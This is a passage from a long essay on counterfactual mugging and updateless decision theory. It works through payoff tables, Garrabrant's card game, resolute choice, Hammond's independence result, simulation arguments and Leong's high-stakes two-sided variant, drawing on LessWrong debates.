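The number comes from the totals for the 200 players, who make $990,000 between them as payers. Suppose 99 more people open the box and find No-mega. If all 299 people are payers, the total is still $990,000. If all 299 are refusers, the total is also $990,000, because the 99 newcomers get $10,000 each. With 100 newcomers, refusers make more in total than payers.

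The obvious reply is that this is irrelevant to someone who has met Omega, whose existence is given in Nesov's problem. One commenter wrote that once Omega "really, really, appears in front of you", the chance that it exists is about 1, while No-mega is still almost certainly not there.

As a point about how Nesov set up his problem, this is correct. He put no No-mega in it, so p is zero and the best policy is to pay. But the reply fails for somebody who has really opened the box. Take p = 1/2, which gives the same prior as the earlier example with Nomega, and follow that person through the game:

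| What the player knows | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The box is still closed | +$2,475 | +$5,000 |
| Omega has come out, coin unknown | +$4,950 | $0 |
| The coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

Refusing is the better policy in the top and bottom rows, and paying is better only in the middle row. The top row averages over everyone who opened a box, the middle row over everyone who met Omega, and the bottom row over everyone whom Omega asked for money. Using the middle row therefore means taking into account that Omega came out but ignoring how the coin landed.

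The player's chance to commit at that moment is a weak reason to prefer the middle row, because Nesov's agent has no such chance. A commitment to pay made then would also cost the player $10,000 in the case where No-mega had come out. Payers who dismiss this loss because they know they aren't in that case are reasoning like refusers, who dismiss the heads case because they know the coin landed tails.

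Another reply in the thread is that you commit to giving $100 only in exactly the situation Nesov described, not to anyone who asks. This narrows the policy sensibly, but No-mega's payment depends on what you would do in exactly that situation. Yudkowsky answered that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega, so he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega forecast what he would do knowing about it. His answer is more helpful because people who have never thought of No-mega can't adjust a policy to suit it, so the calculation with p is advice only for those who give No-mega some probability beforehand.

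For those people, the prior might also contain something like the MetaOmega mentioned earlier. A later commenter calls such a being Metanomega and thinks it about as likely as No-mega. Suppose it gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid Omega. If g is the probability of Nesov's game, n that of No-mega and m that of Metanomega, paying is better when

g × $4,950 > (n − m) × $10,000.

If n and m are equal, they cancel regardless of their size, and agents who pay still do better. But that equality is an assumption about the prior, and nothing in Nesov's game supports it.

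The earlier argument from simplicity would instead keep No-mega's probability low, but a later version of No-mega, from the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, makes that argument less reassuring. In this version, beings reward or punish behaviour in a great many worlds, so a description of them doesn't have to pick out Earth. If an agent's utility is bounded, spreading the rewards over so many worlds arguably means that little utility depends on what happens here. But the beings might reward only those who reject counterfactual muggings in all the other worlds, and then a single payment could forfeit the entire reward.

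One of the 2009 commenters expected to meet neither Omega nor No-mega, but couldn't rule out meeting fallible human versions of both, and so declined to commit either way. That seems reasonable for somebody planning a real life, but it also means accepting that the $4,950 figure establishes little outside the game that produced it.

### A card game without a mugger

Omega and No-mega are each contrived to reward a particular disposition, so a reader may suspect a trick in either case. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised a card game that has the same structure but needs no such being. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*, he prefers the game because the player creates the difficulty by wanting to withhold information.

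*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the problem as a game with two players. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants Bob to think it is Low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

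Bob's losses give him a reason to be honest. If he really thinks the card is High with probability t, his expected loss is

t × (1 − p)² + (1 − t) × p²,

which is smallest when p = t. He is also good at reasoning about Alice, but he sits in another room and can't read her face. They play once.

Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she keeps it hidden and Bob expects her to hide either card, he learns nothing, says 1/2, and she loses 25¢. Showing the card looks plainly better. But if Alice is someone who shows Low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be High, and he will be right. Her four possible policies have these results:

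| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both cards | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show both cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide Low, show High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |

Demski and Garrabrant give average losses of 25¢ for hiding and 50¢ for showing, and say that before the game Alice would want to commit visibly to hiding her card. (The wiki entry wrongly says that always showing the card is better on average.) The other two policies do no better than showing Low, because each also lets Bob work out which card she has. If Bob reasons correctly, his probability p averages 1/2 across many deals, however Alice plays. Her average loss is the average of p², which equals 1/4 plus the variance of p. Any hint that moves Bob's estimate up with one card and down with the other adds to the variance, so she does best by giving none.

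Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The Low card corresponds to tails, since hiding it costs Alice 25¢. The High card corresponds to heads, since she saves 75¢ by being someone who would have hidden a Low card. If 200 Alices are dealt 100 Low cards, they lose $50 in total if they all hide their cards whether High or Low, and $100 if they show Low cards. But the 100 with Low cards are each 25¢ worse off if they hide them, so the two sides can repeat their argument over which group to count.

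The game removes the suspicion that the problem depends on an eccentric benefactor. Bob is an ordinary opponent who draws conclusions from silence, as people do when a politician denies every false rumour and answers "no comment" to the rest. Somebody could still add a No-mega who rewards people for showing Low cards, but the game makes sense without one.

The advantage of hiding holds over a wider range of probabilities than the advantage of paying. Let h be the probability of a High card. If Alice hides both cards, Bob says the probability is h, and she loses h² dollars on average. If she shows Low cards, she loses a dollar whenever the card is High, or h dollars on average. Since h² is less than h for any probability between 0 and 1, hiding is always better, even when High cards are very rare. Hiding has no counterpart to the 1/101 threshold for paying because, when High cards are rare,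 Bob is also less suspicious of a hidden card, so Alice loses less by hiding a Low one.

But Bob has to understand Alice much better than the Predictor has to understand Nesov's agent. Suppose he correctly recognises whether she hides both cards or only High ones with probability r, and trusts his judgement completely. If she hides both, she loses 25¢ when he is right and $1 when he is wrong, because he then takes any hidden card to be High. If she shows Low cards, she loses nothing on those, and with a High card she loses $1 when he is right and 25¢ when he is wrong. Her average losses in dollars are

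hide both: 0.25 × r + 1 × (1 − r) = 1 − 0.75r,

show Low: 0.5 × [1 × r + 0.25 × (1 − r)] = 0.125 + 0.375r.

Hiding is better only when r is greater than 7/9, or about 78%. If Bob judges Alice less accurately than that, she should show her Low card, whether she evaluates the choice by the prior or after looking at the card.

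## From the better policy to the right act

Someone can accept that paying is the better policy and still wonder why they should hand over $100 now. The step from the policy to the act takes an argument with three premises:

1. By the prior, paying on request is a better policy than refusing.
2. A rational agent does what the best policy prescribes, even after learning which situation it is in.
3. The agent had no reason to choose a different policy.

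Together these imply that an agent who has seen tails should pay.

Refusers can accept the first premise, which rests on the $4,950 average. The third premise rules out special circumstances, such as a good chance of meeting No-mega, and Nesov's game has none. So the dispute is over the second premise, which I will call the follow-through premise. CDT and EDT agents, which refuse to pay once they have seen tails, reject it.

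The follow-through premise also goes further than the familiar idea that people should stick to their plans. Nesov's agent has no plan, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The premise must therefore cover a policy that the agent never adopted, and would have adopted only if someone had told it about the game sooner.

### Keeping to a plan

One reason to accept the premise is that a policy already allows for what the agent might learn. Someone who sets out for a shop and goes home on hearing that it has closed is consistent, because they never planned to visit a closed shop. It would be strange to decide at breakfast to go even if the shop is closed, and then to go home on learning that it is. An agent that wants, before the toss, to pay if the coin lands tails, but refuses when it does, seems to do much the same, because it has learned only something its plan already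 took into account.

Decision theorists call this requirement dynamic consistency. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz states it as the principle that choosing a plan is rational if, and only if, following it is rational at every step. But Schwarz considers the principle for situations where the agent gets no relevant information about the world between choices. In Nesov's game, the agent learns how the coin landed before it does anything, so someone can accept the principle in that restricted form and still refuse to pay.

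According to the self-modification argument, which Yudkowsky and one of Nesov's readers had already used, agents that refuse to pay are inconsistent because they would turn themselves into payers if they could. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter concludes from this argument that any agent that endorses its own way of deciding must be fully updateless.

Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) shows that this conclusion is too strong. Stastny calls the modified agent "Son of X", where X is the theory it followed when it changed itself. Son of X does whatever the original agent would have wanted to commit to at that moment, including in games it had not yet thought of. But if the Predictor asks for money before the agent has changed itself, the argument gives it no reason to pay. Stastny describes such an agent as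 "born into" the problem, and Nesov's agent fits that description.

Whether the agent pays also depends on which decision theory it started from. If the Predictor made its forecast before the agent modified itself, Son of CDT refuses to pay, while Son of EDT can still pay. CDT and EDT agents disagree in the same way about whether to commit to paying once the Predictor has scanned them.

In the comments on Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a reader tried to extend the argument to agents who have not modified themselves. The reader argued that if agents generally have reason to become updateless, updateless agents will eventually make most decisions, and it would be odd if updating were correct but almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and no predecessor has bound him. This seems right,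 since a practice can be common for a reason that doesn't apply to everyone.

The reader then suggested that a person could regard not making the resolution at fifteen as a mistake, and act as if they had made it. DiGiovanni did not think it was a mistake. His past self might have wanted him to follow a different plan, but he is deciding from his present perspective.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice offers a way for an agent to follow through on a plan without rewriting itself. *On The Independence Axiom* (Kendiukhov, 2026) summarises the account McClennen gave in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent considers the whole sequence of chance events and choices, picks the plan that is best overall, and carries it out without reconsidering. McClennen contrasts this agent with a naive one, which adopts whatever plan looks best and drops it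 when its preferences change, and a sophisticated one, which predicts its later choices and plans around them.

The difference shows when an agent can buy commitments. Suppose that, before the Predictor makes its forecast, the agent can spend $1 to sign Nesov's contract, under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay. After the coin lands tails, it can spend another $1 to be released from the contract.

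The naive agent signs, intending to pay, then buys its release to save $100. The Predictor foresees this and gives it nothing after heads. The sophisticated agent also foresees this, so it doesn't sign. The resolute agent doesn't need the contract, since it will pay anyway.

| Agent | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, with releases on sale | −$1 | −$2 | −$1.50 |
| Sophisticated, with releases on sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |
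| Sophisticated, with no releases on sale | +$9,999 | −$101 | +$4,949 |
| Resolute | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

When the contract can't be escaped, the sophisticated agent does almost as well as the resolute one, but it has to spend a dollar to bind itself, and a costlier contract would widen the gap. Joe Carlsmith has raised a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker, which DiGiovanni discusses in *Against dynamic consistency*. A traveller dying in the desert would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off their arm if they failed to pay in town, which raises the question of why they shouldn't simply pay without the bomb.

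DiGiovanni answers with a story in which the traveller's mother, who values her child's survival as much as the child does, finds the traveller and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because her child is already safe, and DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in town is in the same position. But the original case is hard because the driver gave the lift on the basis of a forecast about the traveller, and the lift didn't depend on any forecast about the mother. If it had depended on a forecast of whether she would burn the money, people who favour paying would probably say that she should burn it.

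Elliott Thornley, commenting on Kendiukhov's essay, raises a dilemma for resolute choice, which he credits to Gustafsson. If the agent still prefers to keep its money when the time comes to carry out the plan, paying goes against its own preferences. If its preferences have changed to fit the plan, that does not defend the preferences it had before. Kendiukhov replies that an agent can care about the whole course of events from the start, so that the same preference favours the same act at every step.

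In Nesov's game, such an agent would prefer the policy that is best under the prior both before and after seeing tails, so it would never be tempted to keep the $100. This avoids the dilemma only by describing an agent that is already updateless. It gives someone who has seen tails and just wants more money no reason to become updateless.

One advantage of resolute choice over self-modification is that, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes, it doesn't require a separate stage for making commitments. An agent could work out the best plan after the coin lands tails and then carry out its part. But the agent would not have made that plan beforehand, so the ordinary reasons for keeping one's resolutions would not apply.

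### Hammond's result

Peter Hammond's 1988 result, which Kendiukhov also explains, helps to show what an agent actually loses by giving up reconsideration, a step that might seem to put it at risk of exploitation. The result concerns the independence axiom, one of four assumptions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximising expected utility.

The axiom is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, it should still prefer A when there is some chance that it will get a third lottery, C, instead of either. In symbols, for any probability p above zero,

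A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C,

where ≻ means "is preferred to". C appears on both sides, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

Hammond derived this from dynamic consistency and separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. (Decision theorists also call separability "consequentialism", but it has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name.) The derivation goes as follows:

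1. With probability p, an agent will get to choose between A and B. Otherwise it will get C and have no choice to make.
2. Suppose it prefers A to B. If it gets to choose, C is no longer possible, so by separability it chooses A.
3. By dynamic consistency, choosing A must also be the plan it prefers at the start.
4. That plan is the lottery pA + (1 − p)C, and the alternative is pB + (1 − p)C. The agent must therefore prefer the first to the second, whatever C is.

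An agent that violates independence while keeping separability can become a "money pump". Suppose that at the start it prefers a plan to choose B, because of how B combines with C, but that it prefers A once C is no longer possible. A trader can charge it a small fee to switch from A to B at the start, and another to switch back once C is ruled out. The agent ends up with A, which it would have had without trading, and has paid two fees.

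Kendiukhov points out that dynamic consistency is enough to prevent this. An agent that violates independence but sticks to B will turn down the second trade. Hammond's result therefore doesn't rule out rejecting independence safely, provided the agent also gives up separability.

In Nesov's game, the same two principles conflict. After tails, the agent can only lose $100 or lose nothing, so separability requires it to refuse. But paying was part of the best plan, so dynamic consistency requires it to pay. CDT and EDT agents satisfy separability, while updateless agents satisfy dynamic consistency.

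One of Kendiukhov's readers objects that giving up separability means forgoing money, which is also what is wrong with being a money pump. But the money pump's victim is worse off than if it had never traded, whether it gets to choose or receives C, while an agent that pays the Predictor loses $100 after tails but gains $10,000 after heads. One can therefore avoid being pumped to protect one's money and still think that paying the Predictor is a good policy.

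### Does updatelessness undermine expected utility?

Scott Garrabrant went further in a 2022 comment that Kendiukhov quotes, calling expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you observed something else. Updateless agents don't stop caring, so those arguments don't apply to them.

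Kendiukhov agrees. He compares the independence axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that geometry can be consistent without it. He argues that independence and updating both amount to judging each branch by itself, and that rational agents needn't do this.

Suppose a parent has one car to give to one of two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. This preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that if two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them can't be better than either. Now suppose the parent tosses the coin and the daughter wins. A parent who considers only what is still possible will prefer another toss to giving her the car, and will do so after every toss. A parent who gives up separability can give her the car, because the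 toss has already made the choice fair.

The payer in Nesov's game doesn't violate independence in this way. The two policies amount to these lotteries:

pay: 1/2 × ($10,000) + 1/2 × (−$100),

refuse: 1/2 × ($0) + 1/2 × ($0).

(The fractions here are chances of getting each amount, not numbers to multiply out.) The lotteries differ after heads as well as after tails, so they have no common part C to disregard. In Hammond's derivation, the agent gets the same C whatever it would have chosen between A and B. That condition fails here because the Predictor makes the result after heads depend on the choice after tails. An agent can therefore prefer $0 to −$100, prefer the policy of paying, and still satisfy the axiom.

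In fact, an agent that follows UDT always satisfies independence when it compares policies. It ranks each policy f by EU(f), a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities. If it compares f with another policy g, and adds the same chance of some third lottery with expected utility c, it prefers f when

p × EU(f) + (1 − p) × c > p × EU(g) + (1 − p) × c.

The last term cancels, leaving EU(f) > EU(g). What UDT gives up is the requirement to re-rank the remaining acts after each observation.

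Benja Fallenstein made a related defence of expected utility in 2012. She imagined a perfect reasoner choosing among complete plans, each specifying what to do in every conceivable situation. Kendiukhov concedes that independence is nearly trivial in that setting, but replies that real agents decide over time and can't survey every history from outside. That may be a fair objection to Fallenstein's ideal, but it is hard to reconcile with Kendiukhov's appeal to updatelessness, since an updateless agent is supposed to decide by comparing complete plans.

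Garrabrant still has a point about what supports the axiom. UDT satisfies independence because Dai wrote expected utility into its formula, and Hammond's argument can't justify that step to an agent that rejects separability. A participant in another LessWrong discussion argues that an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no other decisions to be consistent with and its preferences between policies could take any form. Commenting on Kendiukhov's essay, Dai says that UDT came partly from asking what happens without independence. When he wrote the theory up, he called expected utility a placeholder for handling mathematical uncertainty, and as far as he knows the problem is still open.

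Updatelessness therefore removes one of the main arguments for independence, but it is not an argument against independence. One updateless parent might toss a coin to decide which child gets the car, and another might not care how the child is chosen. The difference matters little in Nesov's game, because an agent can decide to pay by an ordinary expected-utility calculation over policies.

### Whether the average begs the question

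Chris Leong, another LessWrong contributor, accepts that agents should commit to paying in future games, but doubts that a higher average payoff can justify paying in one already under way. The argument is meant to persuade an agent that the heads branch should affect its decision after tails, because payers do better on average. But that average includes the heads branch, so it will only persuade an agent who already thinks that branch is relevant.

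This is hard to answer as a criticism of the appeal to $4,950 alone. It is especially strong when the agent has never considered the problem before, because the agent then can't say that it is carrying out a decision it made when heads was still possible.

The best reply in the exchange appeals to the purpose of decision theory. People who discuss counterfactual mugging are usually working out how to decide in cases they haven't yet met. For them, heads and tails are both possible, and the policy of paying has the higher expected value. The description of the problem also has to include both outcomes of the coin flip, because if Omega asked for $100 with no possibility of a reward, it would be a different problem.

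The person making this reply also thinks it is circular to judge the act by what is still possible. An EDT agent that asks which choice has the highest expected value in its current situation will approve of EDT, because that is EDT's own standard. Almost any theory could pass a test based on its own standard. On this view, a better test is which theory the agent would adopt now for its future decisions.

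Leong replies that one can equally well imagine a mugging already under way, with no time to prepare. He also raises the stakes by supposing that the agent has to lose a hand, and that the reward would have been its life if the coin had landed the other way. He thinks a person in that position would be very tempted to keep the hand, and asks why a commitment they never made should matter. His opponent compares the case to a pact between people who would each risk serious harm to save the other, and argues that losing a hand could still be a good bargain because one's life might have been at stake instead. Leong answers that this won't persuade an agent that doesn't care about what might have happened.

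Neither Leong nor his opponent has a neutral starting point. Leong admits that he considers only the actual branch by default and hasn't argued for this from first principles. His opponent admits that an agent might reasonably refuse a few times before learning to pay. The argument about future decisions is convincing for anyone who has time to think ahead, but it doesn't apply to the agent in Nesov's story. A different argument eventually led Leong to favour paying. In a two-sided version of the game, refusing does worse however the coin lands.

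### A good disposition and a good act

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about whether a good disposition always leads to good acts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nothing like this will ever happen again. Because the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, a person known to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who already has been, since for them "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table".

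He agrees that an engineer might ask which decision rule would earn an agent the most over its lifetime, and that the answer could be a rule that refuses blackmail. But he doesn't think this settles what the agent should do when it has to choose. By the same distinction, a refuser in Nesov's game can accept that it is good to be the kind of agent that pays, and still refuse after tails because paying then can't win the $10,000.

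The obvious reply is that an agent can't have the profitable disposition and also refuse whenever it is asked to pay, because a reliable Predictor rewards only agents that really would pay after tails. If the disposition is worth having, the agent has to accept occasionally losing $100. But this doesn't refute Schwarz, who mentions that decision theorists commonly accept that it is sometimes better to be irrational. On that view, an agent might have good reason to make itself irrational and would then pay irrationally. People who favour paying find this unacceptable, because they expect a theory of rationality to recommend following it.

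*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating these theories as a "generalized precommitment" to act as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act. If that is right, the two sides are often answering different questions, one about which commitments to make and the other about which act is best once a situation has arisen. They could agree about everything except what an agent should do when it has no commitment in place, which is the case Nesov describes.

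DiGiovanni goes further than Schwarz and rejects the idea that an agent's past and present selves should be judged together. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, which treats a person at one time as a separate decision-maker from the same person at another. On this view, your earlier self can bind you or try to influence you, as another person could. But its intention that you pay doesn't oblige you to, just as one person's endorsement of a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it.

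This seems to conflict with ordinary life, where people act on earlier intentions all the time. DiGiovanni says that in most such cases, nothing relevant has changed since the person formed the intention, or the intention has already settled what they will do. People also give their later selves reasons to follow through. Someone who has decided to go to the gym may feel worse about turning back than about exercising, and someone who promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about revealing it. In a predictor problem, however, the later self has learned something decisive and still has a choice to make.

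He also considers the proposal that the later self is choosing a policy rather than an act. He would say that paying is the best policy only by a prior that is uncertain about the coin, and the later self knows how the coin landed. This reverses Leong's objection, since telling the agent to choose a policy by the prior assumes that the agent should set aside what it knows. The drawback of DiGiovanni's position is that a person's successive selves can each act rationally and together do worse than they could have done. In Nesov's game that drawback is fairly small, since refusers forgo $4,950 in expectation but never actually lose any money.

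### Caring about the other side of the coin

Schwarz suggests that an engineer could make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about, for instance by giving it enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. Similarly, an agent in counterfactual mugging might pay because it cares about the version of itself that would have seen heads, even if that version doesn't exist.

Let w be the weight that it gives to a dollar for its counterpart, compared with a weight of 1 for a dollar of its own. With a fair coin and a perfect Predictor, the agent pays when

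w × $10,000 > $100,

or when w exceeds 0.01. An agent that cares a hundred times less about its counterpart than about itself is just at the point of indifference, and one that cares slightly more will pay.

If the reward is only $101, the condition becomes w × $101 > $100, so w has to exceed about 0.99. An updateless agent still pays, because with a fair coin it gives equal weight to both sides and expects to gain 50¢. Most people who pay for the chance of $10,000 would probably hesitate here. Nesov's stakes are therefore a poor test of whether someone is updateless, since a little sympathy for an unreal counterpart is also enough to make someone pay when the reward is $10,000, but not when it is $101.

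Doubt about decision theory, like sympathy, can lead someone to pay. Suppose someone leans towards refusing but thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the other side of the coin should count in full. Weighting the reward by that chance gives 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, which is more than the $100 request, so they pay. With a reward of $101, the same calculation gives $2.02, so they refuse. This way of handling doubt may be sensible for someone facing a real Predictor, but it doesn't help decide which theory is right.

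Stastny notes that caring about other possible worlds can give an agent born into the problem a reason to pay, even if it hasn't modified itself beforehand. The agent must also regard its choice as connected with what happens in the other world, so the motivation works for EDT agents but not for orthodox CDT agents, whose payment causes nothing there.

But an agent needn't care about counterfactual worlds. In the discussion of his 2024 essay, DiGiovanni remarks that he doesn't care about them when the real world has its own problems. Nesov stipulated that his agent doesn't care about the branches where the coin landed heads. Caring about counterfactual worlds explains why some agents would pay, but defenders of the follow-through premise want to show that even an agent who doesn't care about them should pay.

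### Suspecting a simulation

An agent can also pay because it suspects it is the Predictor's simulation, and with Nesov's stakes a slight suspicion is enough. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that such uncertainty would make both CDT and EDT agents behave updatelessly.

It doesn't always do so. Suppose the Predictor asks for $101 after tails, and after heads gives $100 to anyone it expects to pay. The policy of paying is worth

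0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50,

so an updateless agent refuses. Now suppose that after heads the Predictor runs two simulations to make its forecast, and each has the same experience as a real person being asked for money. An agent having that experience might reason that two of the three possible places it could be are simulations. If it takes paying to be worth $100 to the original when it is simulated, and to cost $101 when it is real, the expected value of paying is

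2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

It pays, and would go on paying in every such game, even though it loses money in the long run. In 200 games with 100 heads, the original agents would collect $10,000 and spend $10,100. The calculation goes wrong because it counts the reward once for each simulation, when two simulations produce only one reward between them. If each simulation gets credit for $50, the expected value becomes

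2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33,

and the agent refuses. With this correction, the sign of the result is the same as for the policy, however many simulations the Predictor runs.

Not every agent can use this correction. An EDT agent takes its own payment as evidence that the other simulation pays too, so if the coin landed heads, it expects the whole $100. It then gets the right answer only if it lowers its probability of being simulated to one half. DiGiovanni objects to this fix, arguing that a person's beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on which decision theory they follow.

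He defends his position in an even harder case, based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Scientists toss a coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot tell the awakenings apart. On Sunday, she can bet to win $15 on heads and lose $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can bet to lose $20 on heads and win $5 on tails. These figures leave out tiny sums that make each bet look slightly favourable. If she accepts every bet, she ends up about $5 poorer whichever way the coin lands. But an EDT agent who thinks on waking that tails has a probability of 2/3 will accept them all.

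DiGiovanni says that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she should commit to avoiding this combination. If she can only decide when she wakes, she should take the bet that looks good then, because she no longer has the point of view she had on Sunday. He compares this with counterfactual mugging, where he thinks an agent should commit to paying if it can but shouldn't pay if it was born into the problem. By the same reasoning, an EDT agent that suspects it is one of the two simulations, and has made no commitment, should apparently pay $101 for a $100 reward.

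Stastny has other doubts about relying on simulations. Nesov required the Predictor to be honest, and a Predictor that tells a simulation that a real coin landed tails arguably isn't. The Predictor might also use a simplified simulation that decides differently from the original. Or it might simulate an agent that reasons the same way but wants something else. If the original wants paperclips and the simulation wants staplers, the simulation has no reason to earn paperclips for the original, though the Predictor could still learn from its choice what the original would do. This last problem mainly affects CDT agents, since an EDT agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

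Stastny thinks such complications are a reason to take UDT seriously. An agent that updates needs a way to estimate how likely it is to be a given copy or simulation, and he thinks the case for UDT rests mostly on how dubious these methods are. An updateless agent needs only the prior and the results of each policy. DiGiovanni thinks an agent still has reasons to form beliefs about where it is that don't depend on how it will use them, and that choices based on those beliefs aren't mistaken just because they do worse when judged by the prior.

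## The high-stakes variant

People who refuse in Nesov's game never lose money, whichever way the coin lands. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), Leong describes a game in which they lose a million dollars either way. It has six steps:

1. The Predictor, which is never wrong, tosses a coin.
2. It predicts what the agent would choose if the coin had landed the other way, writes the prediction down and seals it in an envelope.
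3. It explains the whole game to the agent, including how the coin landed.
4. It asks the agent for $1.
5. The agent pays or refuses.
6. The Predictor opens the envelope. If the prediction is that the agent would have refused, the Predictor does $1 million of damage to the agent.

If the coin lands heads, the envelope holds a prediction of what the agent would have done after tails, and the agent must decide without seeing it. Nothing the agent does now can change that prediction. Its choice after heads would have affected the damage only if the coin had landed tails, because the envelope would then have held a prediction of that choice.

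In Leong's game, whether an agent suffers the $1 million in damage depends on whether it would have handed over the $1 if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that pays can therefore still suffer the damage, and one that refuses can escape it. One of Leong's readers took the game for an ordinary threat, in which handing over the dollar prevents the damage.

The game is a revised version of one that Leong and another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, found independently in 2019. In that version, the Predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

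The 2019 game amounts to two copies of Nesov's game played with one coin. In one copy, the player is asked to pay on tails and can be rewarded on heads, and in the other copy the sides are reversed. Before the coin is flipped, paying in one copy has an expected value of $4,950, so paying in both has an expected value of $9,900. Combining the copies also removes the risk, because a player who pays in both always receives the reward from one copy when asked to pay in the other.

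Leong writes that the older version didn't help explain the idea as much as he had hoped. He made the request trivial and replaced the reward with damage. One reader pointed out that this also turns a bribe into extortion. If the agent cares only about dollars, replacing a reward with equal damage doesn't change which policy is best, since it subtracts the same amount from every outcome. The larger change is that the stakes rise from 100 times the request to a million times.

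### Four policies

Because the Predictor makes its request on both sides, the agent has four possible policies:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Always refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Pay only on heads | −$1,000,001 | $0 | −$500,000.50 |
| Pay only on tails | $0 | −$1,000,001 | −$500,000.50 |

An agent that pays only on heads gets the worst possible result when the coin lands heads. It hands over its dollar, and the Predictor then opens the envelope, finds that the agent would have refused after tails, and does the damage. If the coin lands tails, the agent keeps its dollar and suffers nothing, because it would have paid after heads. The last policy, paying only on tails, gives the same results with heads and tails swapped.

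Always paying leaves an agent $999,999 better off than always refusing, whether the coin lands heads or tails. In Nesov's game, payers were richer overall but refusers were richer among those who saw tails, so each camp could choose to count the group that favored its policy. Here, payers do better both among those who see heads and among those who see tails. If 200 people play with separate coins, they lose a total of $200 if they all pay and $200 million if they all refuse. The totals would be the same if they all shared one coin.

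This also avoids a difficulty that *Decision Theory is multifaceted* raises about Nesov's game. Supporters of paying tell an agent to maximise value "from the start", but the start could be the moment of decision, the agent's first conscious moment or the beginning of space-time. In the high-stakes variant, an agent choosing between always paying and always refusing gets the same answer whichever of these counts as the start.

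The mixed policies are another matter. An agent that pays only on tails does a dollar better than a consistent payer if the coin lands heads, and a million dollars worse if it lands tails. To rank these two policies, one needs a prior. If h is the probability of heads, paying only on tails costs

$1,000,001 × (1 − h)

on average, compared with a certain $1 for always paying. Always paying is better unless the probability of tails is below 1 in 1,000,001. With a fair coin the comparison isn't close, but it is still an average, like the $4,950 in Nesov's game.

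Leong has described the two-sided game as all-upside in Demski's sense, meaning that updateless reasoning leaves the agent better off in the situation where it is deciding. This is true compared with always refusing, but not for an agent that would have paid on the other side anyway, because that agent would be a dollar better off refusing here.

### A dilemma between two selves

The four policies produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The players are the agent after seeing heads and the agent after seeing tails, only one of which ever has to decide. From best to worst, the results for each self are $0 if it refuses and the other would have paid, −$1 if both would pay, −$1,000,000 if both would refuse, and −$1,000,001 if it pays and the other would have refused. Refusing saves each self $1 whatever the other would do, but if both reason this way, each faces a loss of $1,000,000.

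Leong likens a refusal to pressing a button that saves a trivial amount given how the coin landed, but destroys a great deal of value in the case where it landed the other way. An agent that doesn't care about the other case presses the button. It would also have pressed the button if the coin had landed the other way, so it suffers the damage itself.

Real prisoners might cooperate because they have made a bargain or fear retaliation. The two selves never meet, so their only reason to cooperate is their resemblance to each other.

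Two games in the LessWrong thread *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* show how much that resemblance can vary. In the first, Omega kidnaps you and an alien and tosses a coin to decide which of you chooses. If you are the one choosing, you can let the alien die or give up an arm so that you both survive. Omega then wipes your memory. You know nothing about the alien's values, so your choice is very weak evidence of what the alien would have done in your place.

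A commenter proposed the second game, in which you play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of yourself that saw the other side of Omega's coin. That version shares your values and way of thinking, and differs only in the news it received. The commenter thought most readers would cooperate here, and hoped this would persuade them not to defect against their "counterfactual cousins" in Nesov's game merely because those cousins aren't real.

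### What the theories recommend

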